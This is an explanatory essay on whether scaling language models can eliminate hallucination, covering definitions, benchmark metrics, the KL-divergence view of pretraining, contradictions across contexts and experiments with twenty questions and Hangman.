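# Can scaling language models eliminate hallucination?

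## What do hallucination, scaling and consistency mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are false and read much like the true ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Larger models predict text better than smaller ones, which raises the hope that a large enough model would stop hallucinating. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions, because researchers use several of the key terms in more than one sense.

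### Training and scaling

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far (the context), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on alternatives such as "a" or "located". The program running the model picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. A page of text takes several hundred steps.

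The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in the text marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts pretraining, where the model gets only positive examples of fluent language, with ordinary machine learning, where a program might learn from photographs labelled "cat" or "dog".

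Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the base model may continue it with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, developers train a separate model to predict those rankings, and they then train the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Pretraining and post-training both shape the assistant's behaviour but have different goals, so a limit on what pretraining can achieve does not necessarily apply to the finished assistant.

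Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. A scaling law is the observed pattern that the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token, falls smoothly and predictably as these three grow. Developers can fit this curve to small training runs and forecast the loss of a much larger run before starting it. Each further drop in loss takes more scaling than the last. The loss is also an average over every token in the text, including many that are matters of grammar, style or topic. A forecast of the loss therefore doesn't show how many of the model's statements will be true, and researchers have to measure that separately.

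### What counts as a hallucination

"Hallucination" was first used in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once chatbots began to answer questions on every subject, the word came to mean, for most authors, a false statement about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and give an example that these usages classify differently. A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question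 answering might call it correct.

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who calls an output a hallucination should first specify three things. The reference world is whatever settles what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy is a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together these determine whether each claim in an output is true, false or unknown, and an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. The reply about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the passage is the reference world and overrides outside knowledge, but not if the reference world is the real world.

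The definition covers quite different tasks. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse, even though the model was given no document. If a web-browsing program reports clicking a "Submit" button when the page's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", the reference is the page.

Liu and colleagues' definition gives a claim that nobody can check the value "unknown" and does not count it as a hallucination. Huang and colleagues do count unverifiable inventions, such as a reply that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of a "Parisian tiger". Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word for errors in the model's internal picture of the world, excluding cases in which training has rewarded a confident tone in spite of uncertainty. However, their formula uses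 only the output, so a confident guess that turns out false still counts as a hallucination. Question-and-answer tests have the same limitation. In practice, then, a hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or that contradicts the source the model was told to follow.

A reference world can also differ from ordinary truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a mathematical framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, which defines a "fact" as any statement that has a non-zero chance of appearing in the source of the training text. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and any other statement counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that treating all the training text as true is a significant simplification. It allows them to prove theorems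 without a theory of truth, but the theorems apply to real falsehoods only to the extent that the source is accurate and complete.

### Truth and consistency

Falsehood, contradiction of a source and self-contradiction are different faults, and Huang and colleagues give an example of each. A reply that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone is false. A summary that puts the origin of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa contradicts the passage it summarises, which gives the Great Lakes region. A worked solution that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3 contradicts itself. An answer can be false without contradicting itself, as the Edison reply is. The reply about Holmes contradicts its source but is true of the real world. A self-contradictory answer, however, always contains a falsehood, because two statements that contradict each other cannot both be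 true.

A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together. Any set of true statements is therefore consistent, but consistent statements can all be false, as with the claims that Spain is in South America, that Paris is in Spain and that Paris is in South America. A detective who catches a witness in a contradiction learns that some part of the story is untrue, though not which part. The detective learns rather little from a consistent story, because a careful liar could tell one too.

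Language models complicate this because their statements are scattered over millions of separate conversations. When researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, they got three different dates. Each was plausible, so a user who received only one would have had no reason to suspect it. Someone who saw all three would know that at most one could be right, even without looking up the birthday. In fact, all three were wrong. If the chatbot had given the same wrong date each time, checking its answers for contradictions would not have revealed the error.

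Local predictive fit is how well a model predicts text within a given context or document, and pretraining improves it. Global consistency means that the model's answers across separate contexts could all be true together.

### Measuring hallucination

Most tests of factual hallucination use short questions with a single correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 such questions. Its grading program marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The program is strict about hedging. A response that names the right goalscorer but adds that another player may also have scored is marked incorrect. Responses marked "not attempted", such as "I don't know", are abstentions.

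Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 79 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. Model B gets 10 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on 83.

| Measure | How to compute it | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 79% | 10% | A |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 12% | 7% | B |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 12/21 = 57% | 7/90 = 8% | B |
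| Correct given attempted | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 79/91 = 87% | 10/17 = 59% | A |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 67 | 3 | A |

Model A is a much better source of facts, and its answers are more trustworthy. Model B gives fewer wrong answers, mainly because it seldom answers. The hallucination rate measures restraint. It is calculated only on the questions a model didn't get right, as the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The two rates in the table therefore cover different questions. Model A's rate covers 21 questions, which were presumably hard, while model B's covers 90, many of which model A answered correctly.

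The hallucination rate can therefore rise while a model improves in other respects. If an earlier version of model A had 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, its error rate was 20% and its hallucination rate 40%. The newer version has a lower error rate, 12%, but a higher hallucination rate, 57%. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless.

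*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the hallucination rate in this way, but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps that definition. Other papers use the same name for other quantities, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is the error rate in the table. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes correct abstentions in "accuracy". If every abstention in the invented example counted as correct, model A would score 88% and model B 93%, which would reverse their ranking on accuracy.

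The net score also depends on the penalty chosen for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for each, and concede that a program that always abstained would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. Wei and colleagues suggest that users set the penalty to suit their own purposes. Of the two invented models, model A stays ahead until the penalty for a wrong answer is about 14 times the credit for a right one. By then both models score far below zero, so a program that always abstains beats them both.

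Calibration, which none of these counts measures, is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 75% of the answers to which it attaches 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and by asking the same question 100 times to see whether the more frequent answers were more often right. Model B, with 10 right out of 17 attempts, would be well calibrated if it attached about 60% confidence to each of those answers. Model A would be overconfident if it attached 99% confidence to answers of which 87% are right. So a model can be calibrated and know very little. Calibration also doesn't prevent false answers by itself, since a model that answers every question with 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time, still gets 40% of them wrong. To reduce that share, it also needs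 a rule for when to abstain.

### The argument against scaling

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that scale cannot eliminate hallucination. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token, in which true and false continuations are drawn from the same probability distribution. On their account, a larger model estimates the probabilities better and so becomes more fluent and coherent, but its output matches the facts only where the patterns in the text happen to match them, or where an outside mechanism checks it.

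A narrower argument starts from the same observation about training and needs no view on whether models represent the world at all. It turns on consistency:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people write, and scaling makes the model better at this.
2. Success at this task does not require that the model's statements, taken together across contexts, could all be true.
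3. If a model's statements could not all be true together, at least one of them is false.

Conclusion: scaling alone cannot eliminate hallucination.

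## What does training on human text reward?

Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the whole range of what people write, including their mistakes, in the same proportions.

### Splitting the loss

Let *p* be the distribution of human text, so that *p*(*x*) is the probability that a document picked at random from human writing is *x*. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to the same document. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the training documents. This is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *q*(*x*) over documents from *p*. The loss splits into two terms:

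cross-entropy loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The entropy of human text, H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*), measures how unpredictable people's writing is. It doesn't depend on *q*, so changing the model can't reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], is the extra loss from using *q* when the text follows *p*. It is never negative and equals zero only when *q* = *p*. Both terms are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses this split to interpret measured loss curves and treats the divergence as the part that shrinks as models grow.

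Since training can reduce only the divergence, the best possible model is an exact copy of the human distribution. Suppose that 70% of texts about a certain bridge say it opened in 1912 and 30% say 1913, and that nothing earlier in a text indicates which year will follow. Four models would score as follows at that point:

| Probability given to 1912 | Probability given to 1913 | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
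|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.389 | 0.778 |

If the bridge opened in 1912, the model in the last row is the most truthful but has the highest loss, higher than that of a coin toss. The model with the lowest loss gives the false year three times in ten. If the bridge opened in 1913, every number in the table stays the same, but the model with the lowest loss is wrong seven times in ten.

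That model is calibrated, but only about what texts state. Its 70% is the correct probability that the next text will give 1912 as the year the bridge opened. The probability that the bridge did open in 1912 is a different quantity, which depends on factors such as how many of the writers copied from one another.

### From tokens to documents

It is tempting to think that a next-token predictor only has to make each token plausible after the last few, whatever happens to the text as a whole. The chain rule for KL divergence rules this out. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, write the rule as an exact equality:

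KL over whole documents = the sum, over all positions, of the average KL for the next token given the preceding human text

If the divergence is zero at every position, it is also zero for whole documents, so a perfect next-token predictor would produce each document exactly as often as it occurs in human writing. If the last chapter of a detective novel depends on a clue in the first, the predictor must reproduce that dependence, so "local" in "local predictive fit" can't mean "one token at a time".

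Suppose every text about the bridge gives the year twice, and no writer changes the year halfway. A model that predicts 70/30 at both mentions, regardless of the first, has an excess loss of 0.61 nats per text. A model that predicts 70/30 at the first mention and then repeats the year given there has none. Pretraining therefore rewards consistency within a document, to the extent that writers are consistent. Across documents, it rewards reproducing the disagreement among writers. If two users ask the perfect model for the year in separate conversations, they get different years 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), as often as two randomly chosen writers disagree.

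*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) treats training text as the work of many writers with different belief states. A belief state is a description of the world as the writer takes it to be, and it shapes what the writer says. The training text doesn't label which belief state is behind each document. One of the paper's examples is "We swung our swords", a line from a poem in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók, which is much more probable from Ragnar than from someone reviewing a coffee maker online. A perfect model of this text would continue the poem as Ragnar and the review as the reviewer. The loss rewards the model for fitting all of these documents, but nothing in it rewards merging the writers' beliefs into one description of the world.

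### How false can a well-fitted model be?

Let F be the set of documents that contain a falsehood. People write such documents with probability *p*(F), and the model generates them with probability *q*(F). A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the difference:

|*q*(F) − *p*(F)| ≤ √(KL(*p*‖*q*)/2)

The inequality holds for any set of documents, so it applies whatever the facts are. A model that is close enough to human text produces false text about as often as it appears in human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar guarantee for any quality score between 0 and 1, such as the correctness of a generated proof.

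If 5% of human documents contain a falsehood and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the square root of half the divergence is 0.1, so at most 15% of the model's documents contain one. However, this divergence is for a whole document, and by the chain rule it accumulates with length. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound √5, or about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once it reaches 1, which happens at 200 tokens.

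Even when the bound guarantees nothing, the model's output may be true, because the excess loss may have nothing to do with facts. If a document involves twenty independent choices between two equally common phrasings, and the model gives one phrasing 90% probability each time, the excess loss is about 10 nats without a single false statement. Falsehoods can add much less. If all human text were true, and a model put 10% of its probability on documents containing a falsehood but otherwise matched human text perfectly, it would give every true document 90% of its proper probability. Its excess loss would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats per document, which is about 0.0001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Pretraining does penalise falsehoods that nobody writes, but the penalty can be tiny compared with the effect of ordinary differences in wording.

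The same inequality gives the best case for scaling. If human text contained no falsehoods, *p*(F) would be zero, and the model's rate of falsehoods would approach zero as the divergence did. Kalai and colleagues accept that a perfect predictor trained on infinite error-free text would generate no falsehoods. Their theorems concern finite text, in which rare facts cause errors even when every training sentence is true. So falsehoods have to come from errors in the text or from an imperfect fit to it, not from next-token prediction itself.

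Some kinds of language model cannot fit their training text perfectly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but in both cases it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much correct text its developers supply.

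Today's models use far more context, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when no available model matches human text exactly, maximum-likelihood training doesn't necessarily select the one that behaves most like it. In their examples a good model exists, yet training selects one whose error grows with the length of the text. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) traces this to the KL divergence, which gives great weight to any text that the model makes very improbable. One rare context can therefore pull training away from settings that work well almost everywhere. Xu and colleagues reply that the growth is an artefact of measuring error by Hellinger distance, another measure of how distributions differ. Measured by KL divergence, the model that training selects is nearly as good as the best one available, given enough data. Hellinger distance seems more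 relevant to hallucination, because it directly limits how much the share of false documents can differ between human text and the model's, whereas a KL divergence of 10 nats leaves that share almost unrestricted.

### The part of the loss that scaling cannot remove

The entropy term reappears in the best-known scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted their losses with a formula in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

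loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. Both shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow. The constant 1.69 remains, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text", the loss of an ideal predictor.

Real models are far from the excess loss of 0.01 nats per token used above. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built with 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula's two shrinking terms add up to about 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats over 1,000 tokens. Reaching 0.01 would take hundreds of trillions of parameters and hundreds of quadrillions of tokens, if the formula still held at that scale.

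Recent models are probably closer to the minimum. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 nats per byte on recent text for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the lowest of the models it compares, against an estimated minimum of 0.317. At about four bytes per token, the gap is roughly 66 nats over 1,000 tokens. The gap is uncertain because the minimum comes from fitting a curve, but on this estimate the bound on falsehoods is still far from informative.

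The irreducible loss includes disagreement among writers. An ideal predictor can't determine in advance which subject or synonym a writer will choose, which accounts for part of the 1.69. It also can't determine which year a writer believes the bridge opened, because the preceding words don't contain the answer, so its loss at that point in the text still averages 0.61 nats. More parameters don't reduce this loss, since the uncertainty is a property of the text. Similarly, in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss of a successfully trained model converges to the entropy rate of its data.

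*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the irreducible loss into a part that more information would remove and a subjective part, such as matters of taste, that no information would remove. Scaling parameters and data changes neither. Majumdar counts factual questions among the tasks where extra context, such as a retrieved document, could in principle remove all of this loss. Such context can make an answer predictable, but a predictable answer can still be false. If the context reveals that a writer relies on a guidebook with the wrong year, the ideal predictor gives the wrong year with near certainty.

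*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) questions whether the irreducible loss has to be large. In a finite collection of text, almost every long passage occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it, and a model with enough context could bring its loss on that collection close to zero. But a model that had memorised every text about the bridge, and could continue each one with the year its writer gave, would still have no basis for choosing between those years in a new conversation.

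The loss alone doesn't show how much of it is irreducible. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that separating the irreducible part, the entropy, from the model's excess loss at a given word would require asking people what they would have written. A low loss on a factual sentence may mean that the model has learned the fact, or only that it has learned an error that writers all repeat.

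### Can a model learn truth from text alone?

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proves a general version of what the table about the bridge showed. For any sentence that a model outputs, we can imagine two worlds, one in which the sentence is true and one in which it is false. Training uses only text, so if the text is the same in both worlds, the model learns the same distribution and, given the same prompt, outputs the same sentence. Its training therefore cannot rule out that the sentence is false. In Bouyamourn's example, the most probable sentence under some training texts and prompts might be that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election, although Joe Biden did.

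A second theorem extends this to training text that contains only true sentences. If the model outputs a new sentence that doesn't paraphrase anything in the training text, the two worlds can agree on every training sentence and differ only on the new one. This is compatible with the limit that Kalai and colleagues describe, because they assume a perfect fit to a source that never produces falsehoods, while Bouyamourn assumes a particular collection of true sentences and a model that can output sentences not drawn from it.

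The theorems are sound, but as Bouyamourn says, they show only that hallucination is always possible, not that language models always hallucinate. They also don't establish how often it happens. And they assume the world can change while the text stays fixed, when in reality the text would change too. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers would have reported it, and a model trained on them would have learned a different distribution. A historian who works only from documents is in the same logical position as the model, because some imaginable world fits all the documents and makes the history false, but historians still become more reliable by reading more documents.

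Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that text could in principle reveal a good deal about meaning. They first assume that writers choose at random among sentences they believe. Then sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when "*x*, then *y*" is as probable as "*x*, then *x* again". For example, everyone who believes that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one, so a writer who has stated the first is as likely to add the second as to repeat the first. Some of those writers don't believe that he has exactly three, so that continuation is less probable. A second proof assumes instead that writers try to be informative and brief. A perfect model of either kind of text would therefore contain the logical relations between sentences, even without labels.

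The proof requires only that writers believe what they write, even if they are wrong, so a model can learn from their text which statements follow from others, but not whose beliefs are correct. By the paper's estimate, reading these relations directly from the frequencies of ten-word sentences would also take about ten million times the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On four broad sets of sentence pairs, the models' probabilities separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and models with a lower loss tended to do better. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Sentences that followed logically from the previous one were more probable than expected,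 apparently because people repeat and explain themselves. So better prediction brings some sensitivity to logical relations, though the original proof's assumptions about writers were partly wrong.

Scaling can make a model's output more accurate even though the training loss has no term for truth. If a small model gives "Paris" a 60% probability after "The capital of France is" and a large one gives it 99%, the large model has the better likelihood and also gives the true answer more often. The claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that scale "sharpens likelihood, not validity" is therefore correct about the training objective but too strong as a prediction about output. They do allow for such cases, but these are normal for well-documented facts, because people often write about what they have seen or looked up.

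Their picture of text generation as a random walk doesn't support the stronger reading either. A program that wrote only accurate encyclopedia articles, one token at a time, would also be taking a random walk. The accuracy of its text depends on the probabilities it uses to choose each token. The training objective doesn't determine how a model arrives at those probabilities, and Merrill, Wu and colleagues' results are evidence against the view that it does so without any sensitivity to meaning.

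### Which premise would a defender of scaling deny?

A defender of scaling should dispute the premise that a model can predict text well without being consistent across contexts. They can accept that pretraining rewards matching human text and that larger models match it better. It is also indisputable that claims which can't all be true include a falsehood.

Whether perfect prediction permits contradictions across conversations depends on the training text. If the text contains no falsehoods, it doesn't, because a perfect model would make only true statements, and true statements are always consistent. If writers disagree and the context doesn't show which of them to follow, perfect prediction guarantees contradictions. A perfect model of the texts about the bridge, for example, has to give both years, because a model that gave only one would have a higher loss.

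The defender must therefore argue that disagreement is rare or that context usually resolves it. This is plausible for facts such as the capital of France, but hard to believe of the web as a whole. Text does contain clues to reliability, such as citations and corrections, and a larger model may make better use of them. Experiments on contradictory training text can test whether models then favour the truth.

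The defender can also argue that a finished assistant doesn't have to sample from the distribution that pretraining produced. A program that always chose the more probable year would answer 1912 in every conversation about the bridge, and it would be correct if most writers were right. But this reply gives up the claim that scaling alone is enough, because the improvement comes from the rule for choosing an answer. The rule also makes the answers worse if the bridge opened in 1913, because the program would never give the correct year, whereas sampling would give it three times in ten.

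## How can plausible statements fail to describe one possible world?

The texts about the bridge contradict each other openly, so anyone who reads one of each kind knows that something is wrong. Other contradictions involve three or more claims, any two of which are consistent. A reader could check every document and compare every pair without finding the contradiction. A model can predict such text perfectly and still give answers that could not all be true in any possible world.

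### Support and feasibility

Let *W* be the set of world-states, where a world-state is a complete assignment of true or false to every claim under discussion. Let C(*x*) be the set of claims that document *x* asserts, a notation that Liu and colleagues use for the claims in a model's output. The support of discourse is the set of documents that people write with non-zero probability:

*S* = {*x* : *p*(*x*) > 0}

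The feasible set contains the collections of claims that at least one world-state makes true together:

*F* = {*K* : some *w* in *W* makes every claim in *K* true}

The support depends on what people write, and the feasible set *F* depends on what the claims mean. Neither depends on which world-state is actual, so any collection of claims outside *F* contains a falsehood whatever the facts are.

A document is feasible if C(*x*) belongs to *F*. Most documents probably are, since people seldom contradict themselves within a page. But two collections can each belong to *F* while their union does not. For example, the claims that the bridge opened in 1912 and that it opened in 1913 are each feasible, but no world-state makes both true.

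Pooling the whole support proves very little, however. Among billions of documents, someone has denied almost every claim, so the pooled claims would be infeasible even if only one writer in a million were wrong. A model that repeated that writer's claims one time in a million would hardly have a hallucination problem. The argument against scaling therefore depends on conflicts among claims that people make often.

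### A loop of three statements

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla may each have attended a meeting. Let A be true if Anna attended, and define B and C in the same way for Ben and Carla. Consider three statements:

- A = B: Anna and Ben both attended or both stayed away.
- B = C: Ben and Carla both attended or both stayed away.
- A ≠ C: exactly one of Anna and Carla attended.

There are eight world-states, which form four pairs:

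| A, B, C | A = B | B = C | A ≠ C | Statements true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all true, or all false | true | true | false | 2 |
| only C differs from the others | true | false | true | 2 |
| only A differs from the others | false | true | true | 2 |
| only B differs from the others | false | false | false | 0 |

Any two of the statements are true together in some row, but no row has all three true. If someone is unsure which of the eight world-states is actual and assigns a probability to each, the probabilities of the three statements add up to the expected number of true statements. This sum can't exceed 2, because no row has more than two true statements.

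If *N* statements cannot all be true, their probabilities in any single distribution over worlds sum to at most *N* − 1 (Abramsky, 2020, *Contextuality*). *Logical Bell Inequalities* (Abramsky and Hardy, 2012) gives a slightly more general bound of *N* − 1 + *P*, where *P* is the probability that all *N* statements are true together.

The frequencies of claims in text can exceed this bound. For example, three groups of writers might each discuss only one of the relations, with 90% of each group asserting the relation in the list and 10% denying it. The three frequencies then sum to 2.7. A perfect text model reproduces all three because it matches what people write in each context, but no distribution over possible worlds could give the relations those probabilities of being true.

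Someone could coherently believe that 1912 is 70% likely and 1913 is 30% likely for the bridge. But no one could coherently treat the frequencies in the loop as confidence, because that would mean being 90% sure of each of three claims when at most two are true. If users ask the model about each relation equally often, the best possible share of true answers is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 63%, whatever happened at the meeting.

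Longer loops are harder to detect. Abramsky discusses chains of any length in which each statement except the last equates two neighbouring variables, and the last reverses the value. Any *N* − 1 of the *N* statements are consistent, so a checker has to examine the whole loop at once. The frequencies also become less useful for detecting longer loops. With 90% agreement on each statement, the frequencies add up to more than *N* − 1 only if the loop has fewer than ten statements. From ten upwards, a single distribution over worlds could account for all the frequencies, although the statements still couldn't all be true.

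*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a study of teams of AI agents, gives a practical example. Three agents record the length of a beam, one in metres, one in millimetres and one in inches. If the conversion from millimetres to inches divides by 25 instead of 25.4, it looks plausible by itself, but a length of 1 m converted to millimetres, then to inches, then back to metres becomes 1.016 m. Heng also found that 23 of 45 public networks of mappings between formal vocabularies contain conflicts that no pairwise check detects. These networks are structured data, so the figure does not estimate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary prose, but it shows that they occur outside logic exercises.

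The general theory comes from quantum physics. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, study experiments in which nobody can measure every quantity at once. Each feasible combination of measurements gives its own table of results. The tables agree wherever they overlap, yet sometimes no single assignment of values, or probability distribution over such assignments, fits them all. They call this contextuality. The same mathematics applies to text, with topics or conversations in place of measurements. Physicists usually take contextuality to suggest that the quantities have no values independent of the measurement. But Anna either attended the meeting or she didn't, so for text the conclusion is that many writers are wrong.

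### From probabilities to answers

A user sees one answer, not the whole distribution, so the effect of these conflicts depends on how the program picks that answer. With sampling, two fresh conversations about the bridge had a 42% chance of disagreeing, and ten had a 97% chance of including at least one disagreement. When two answers disagree, at least one is false, so a 42% disagreement rate implies an error rate of at least 21%, even if nobody knows when the bridge opened. The true error rate is 30% or 70%, depending on which year is right.

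Always giving the most likely answer removes the disagreement about the bridge but makes the answers in the loop inconsistent more often. If the model samples its answers to the three questions in separate conversations, the answers are jointly impossible 76% of the time. This happens when all three follow the majority, with probability 0.9³, or when exactly one does, with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1². If the model always gives the most likely answer, the answers are jointly impossible every time. Yet the best possible share of true answers rises slightly, from 63% to 67%, so accuracy can improve while consistency gets worse.

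This can also happen even when the writers' opinions fit a single distribution over worlds. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q).

| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
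|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Suppose three equally large groups of writers hold the judges' three views. If a program gives the most likely answer to each question, one user will read that the contract was valid, another that the defendant breached it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable. These answers can't all be true in any possible world. Each has a frequency of two thirds, so the sum is exactly 2, the highest that the bound allows for three claims that can't all be true.

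List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets a few modest conditions can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a consistent group judgment on all the questions. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. For instance, it could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then the court would find the defendant liable even though two judges voted against liability.

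In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise has majority support, but all three employees reject the sacrifice. A model of the employees' writing that derived its conclusion from the majority premises would produce an endorsement of the sacrifice. That statement is outside the support of discourse because none of them would write it, so pretraining would penalise the model heavily for giving it much probability.

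### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Giving a chatbot the first role isolates the problem, because the chatbot has to invent the facts. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that the chatbot produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than choosing an object and keeping to it as a person would. At every stage, many objects remain possible. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start.

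*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a classroom version of this test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After establishing that the object was man-made, the user asked whether it was relatively small. Resampling the reply 16 times from the same history gave 14 "yes" answers and 2 "no" answers. A game continued from a "yes" ended at a lamp and one continued from a "no" ended at a car, and both games made sense throughout.

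*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that explains this behaviour. A program whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot leave more than one secret possible and also guarantee answers from one fixed secret. Suppose that two secrets both fit the conversation so far, and that the next question has a different correct answer for each. The program has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same distribution of replies, and that distribution can't be right for both secrets. The proof does not depend on the size of the model.

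In their experiment, models with 20 to 235 billion parameters hosted games of Hangman and played patients with a hidden illness. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked for the secret word or illness. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular candidate, drawn from five that all fitted the conversation. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other four candidates. With just the visible conversation to go on, the models passed only 2% to 26% of the time, though the larger model of each pair did somewhat better.

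These scores are about what one should expect from a host that has no secret, even if it never contradicts itself. Such a host would pass at most 8% of the time if it treated the candidates as equally likely in every branch, though a strong preference for one word would raise that figure. When the researchers let the models keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, the pass rate in Hangman rose to between 82% and 98%, but one model still passed only 16% of the time when playing a patient. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that a hidden monologue could record the object.

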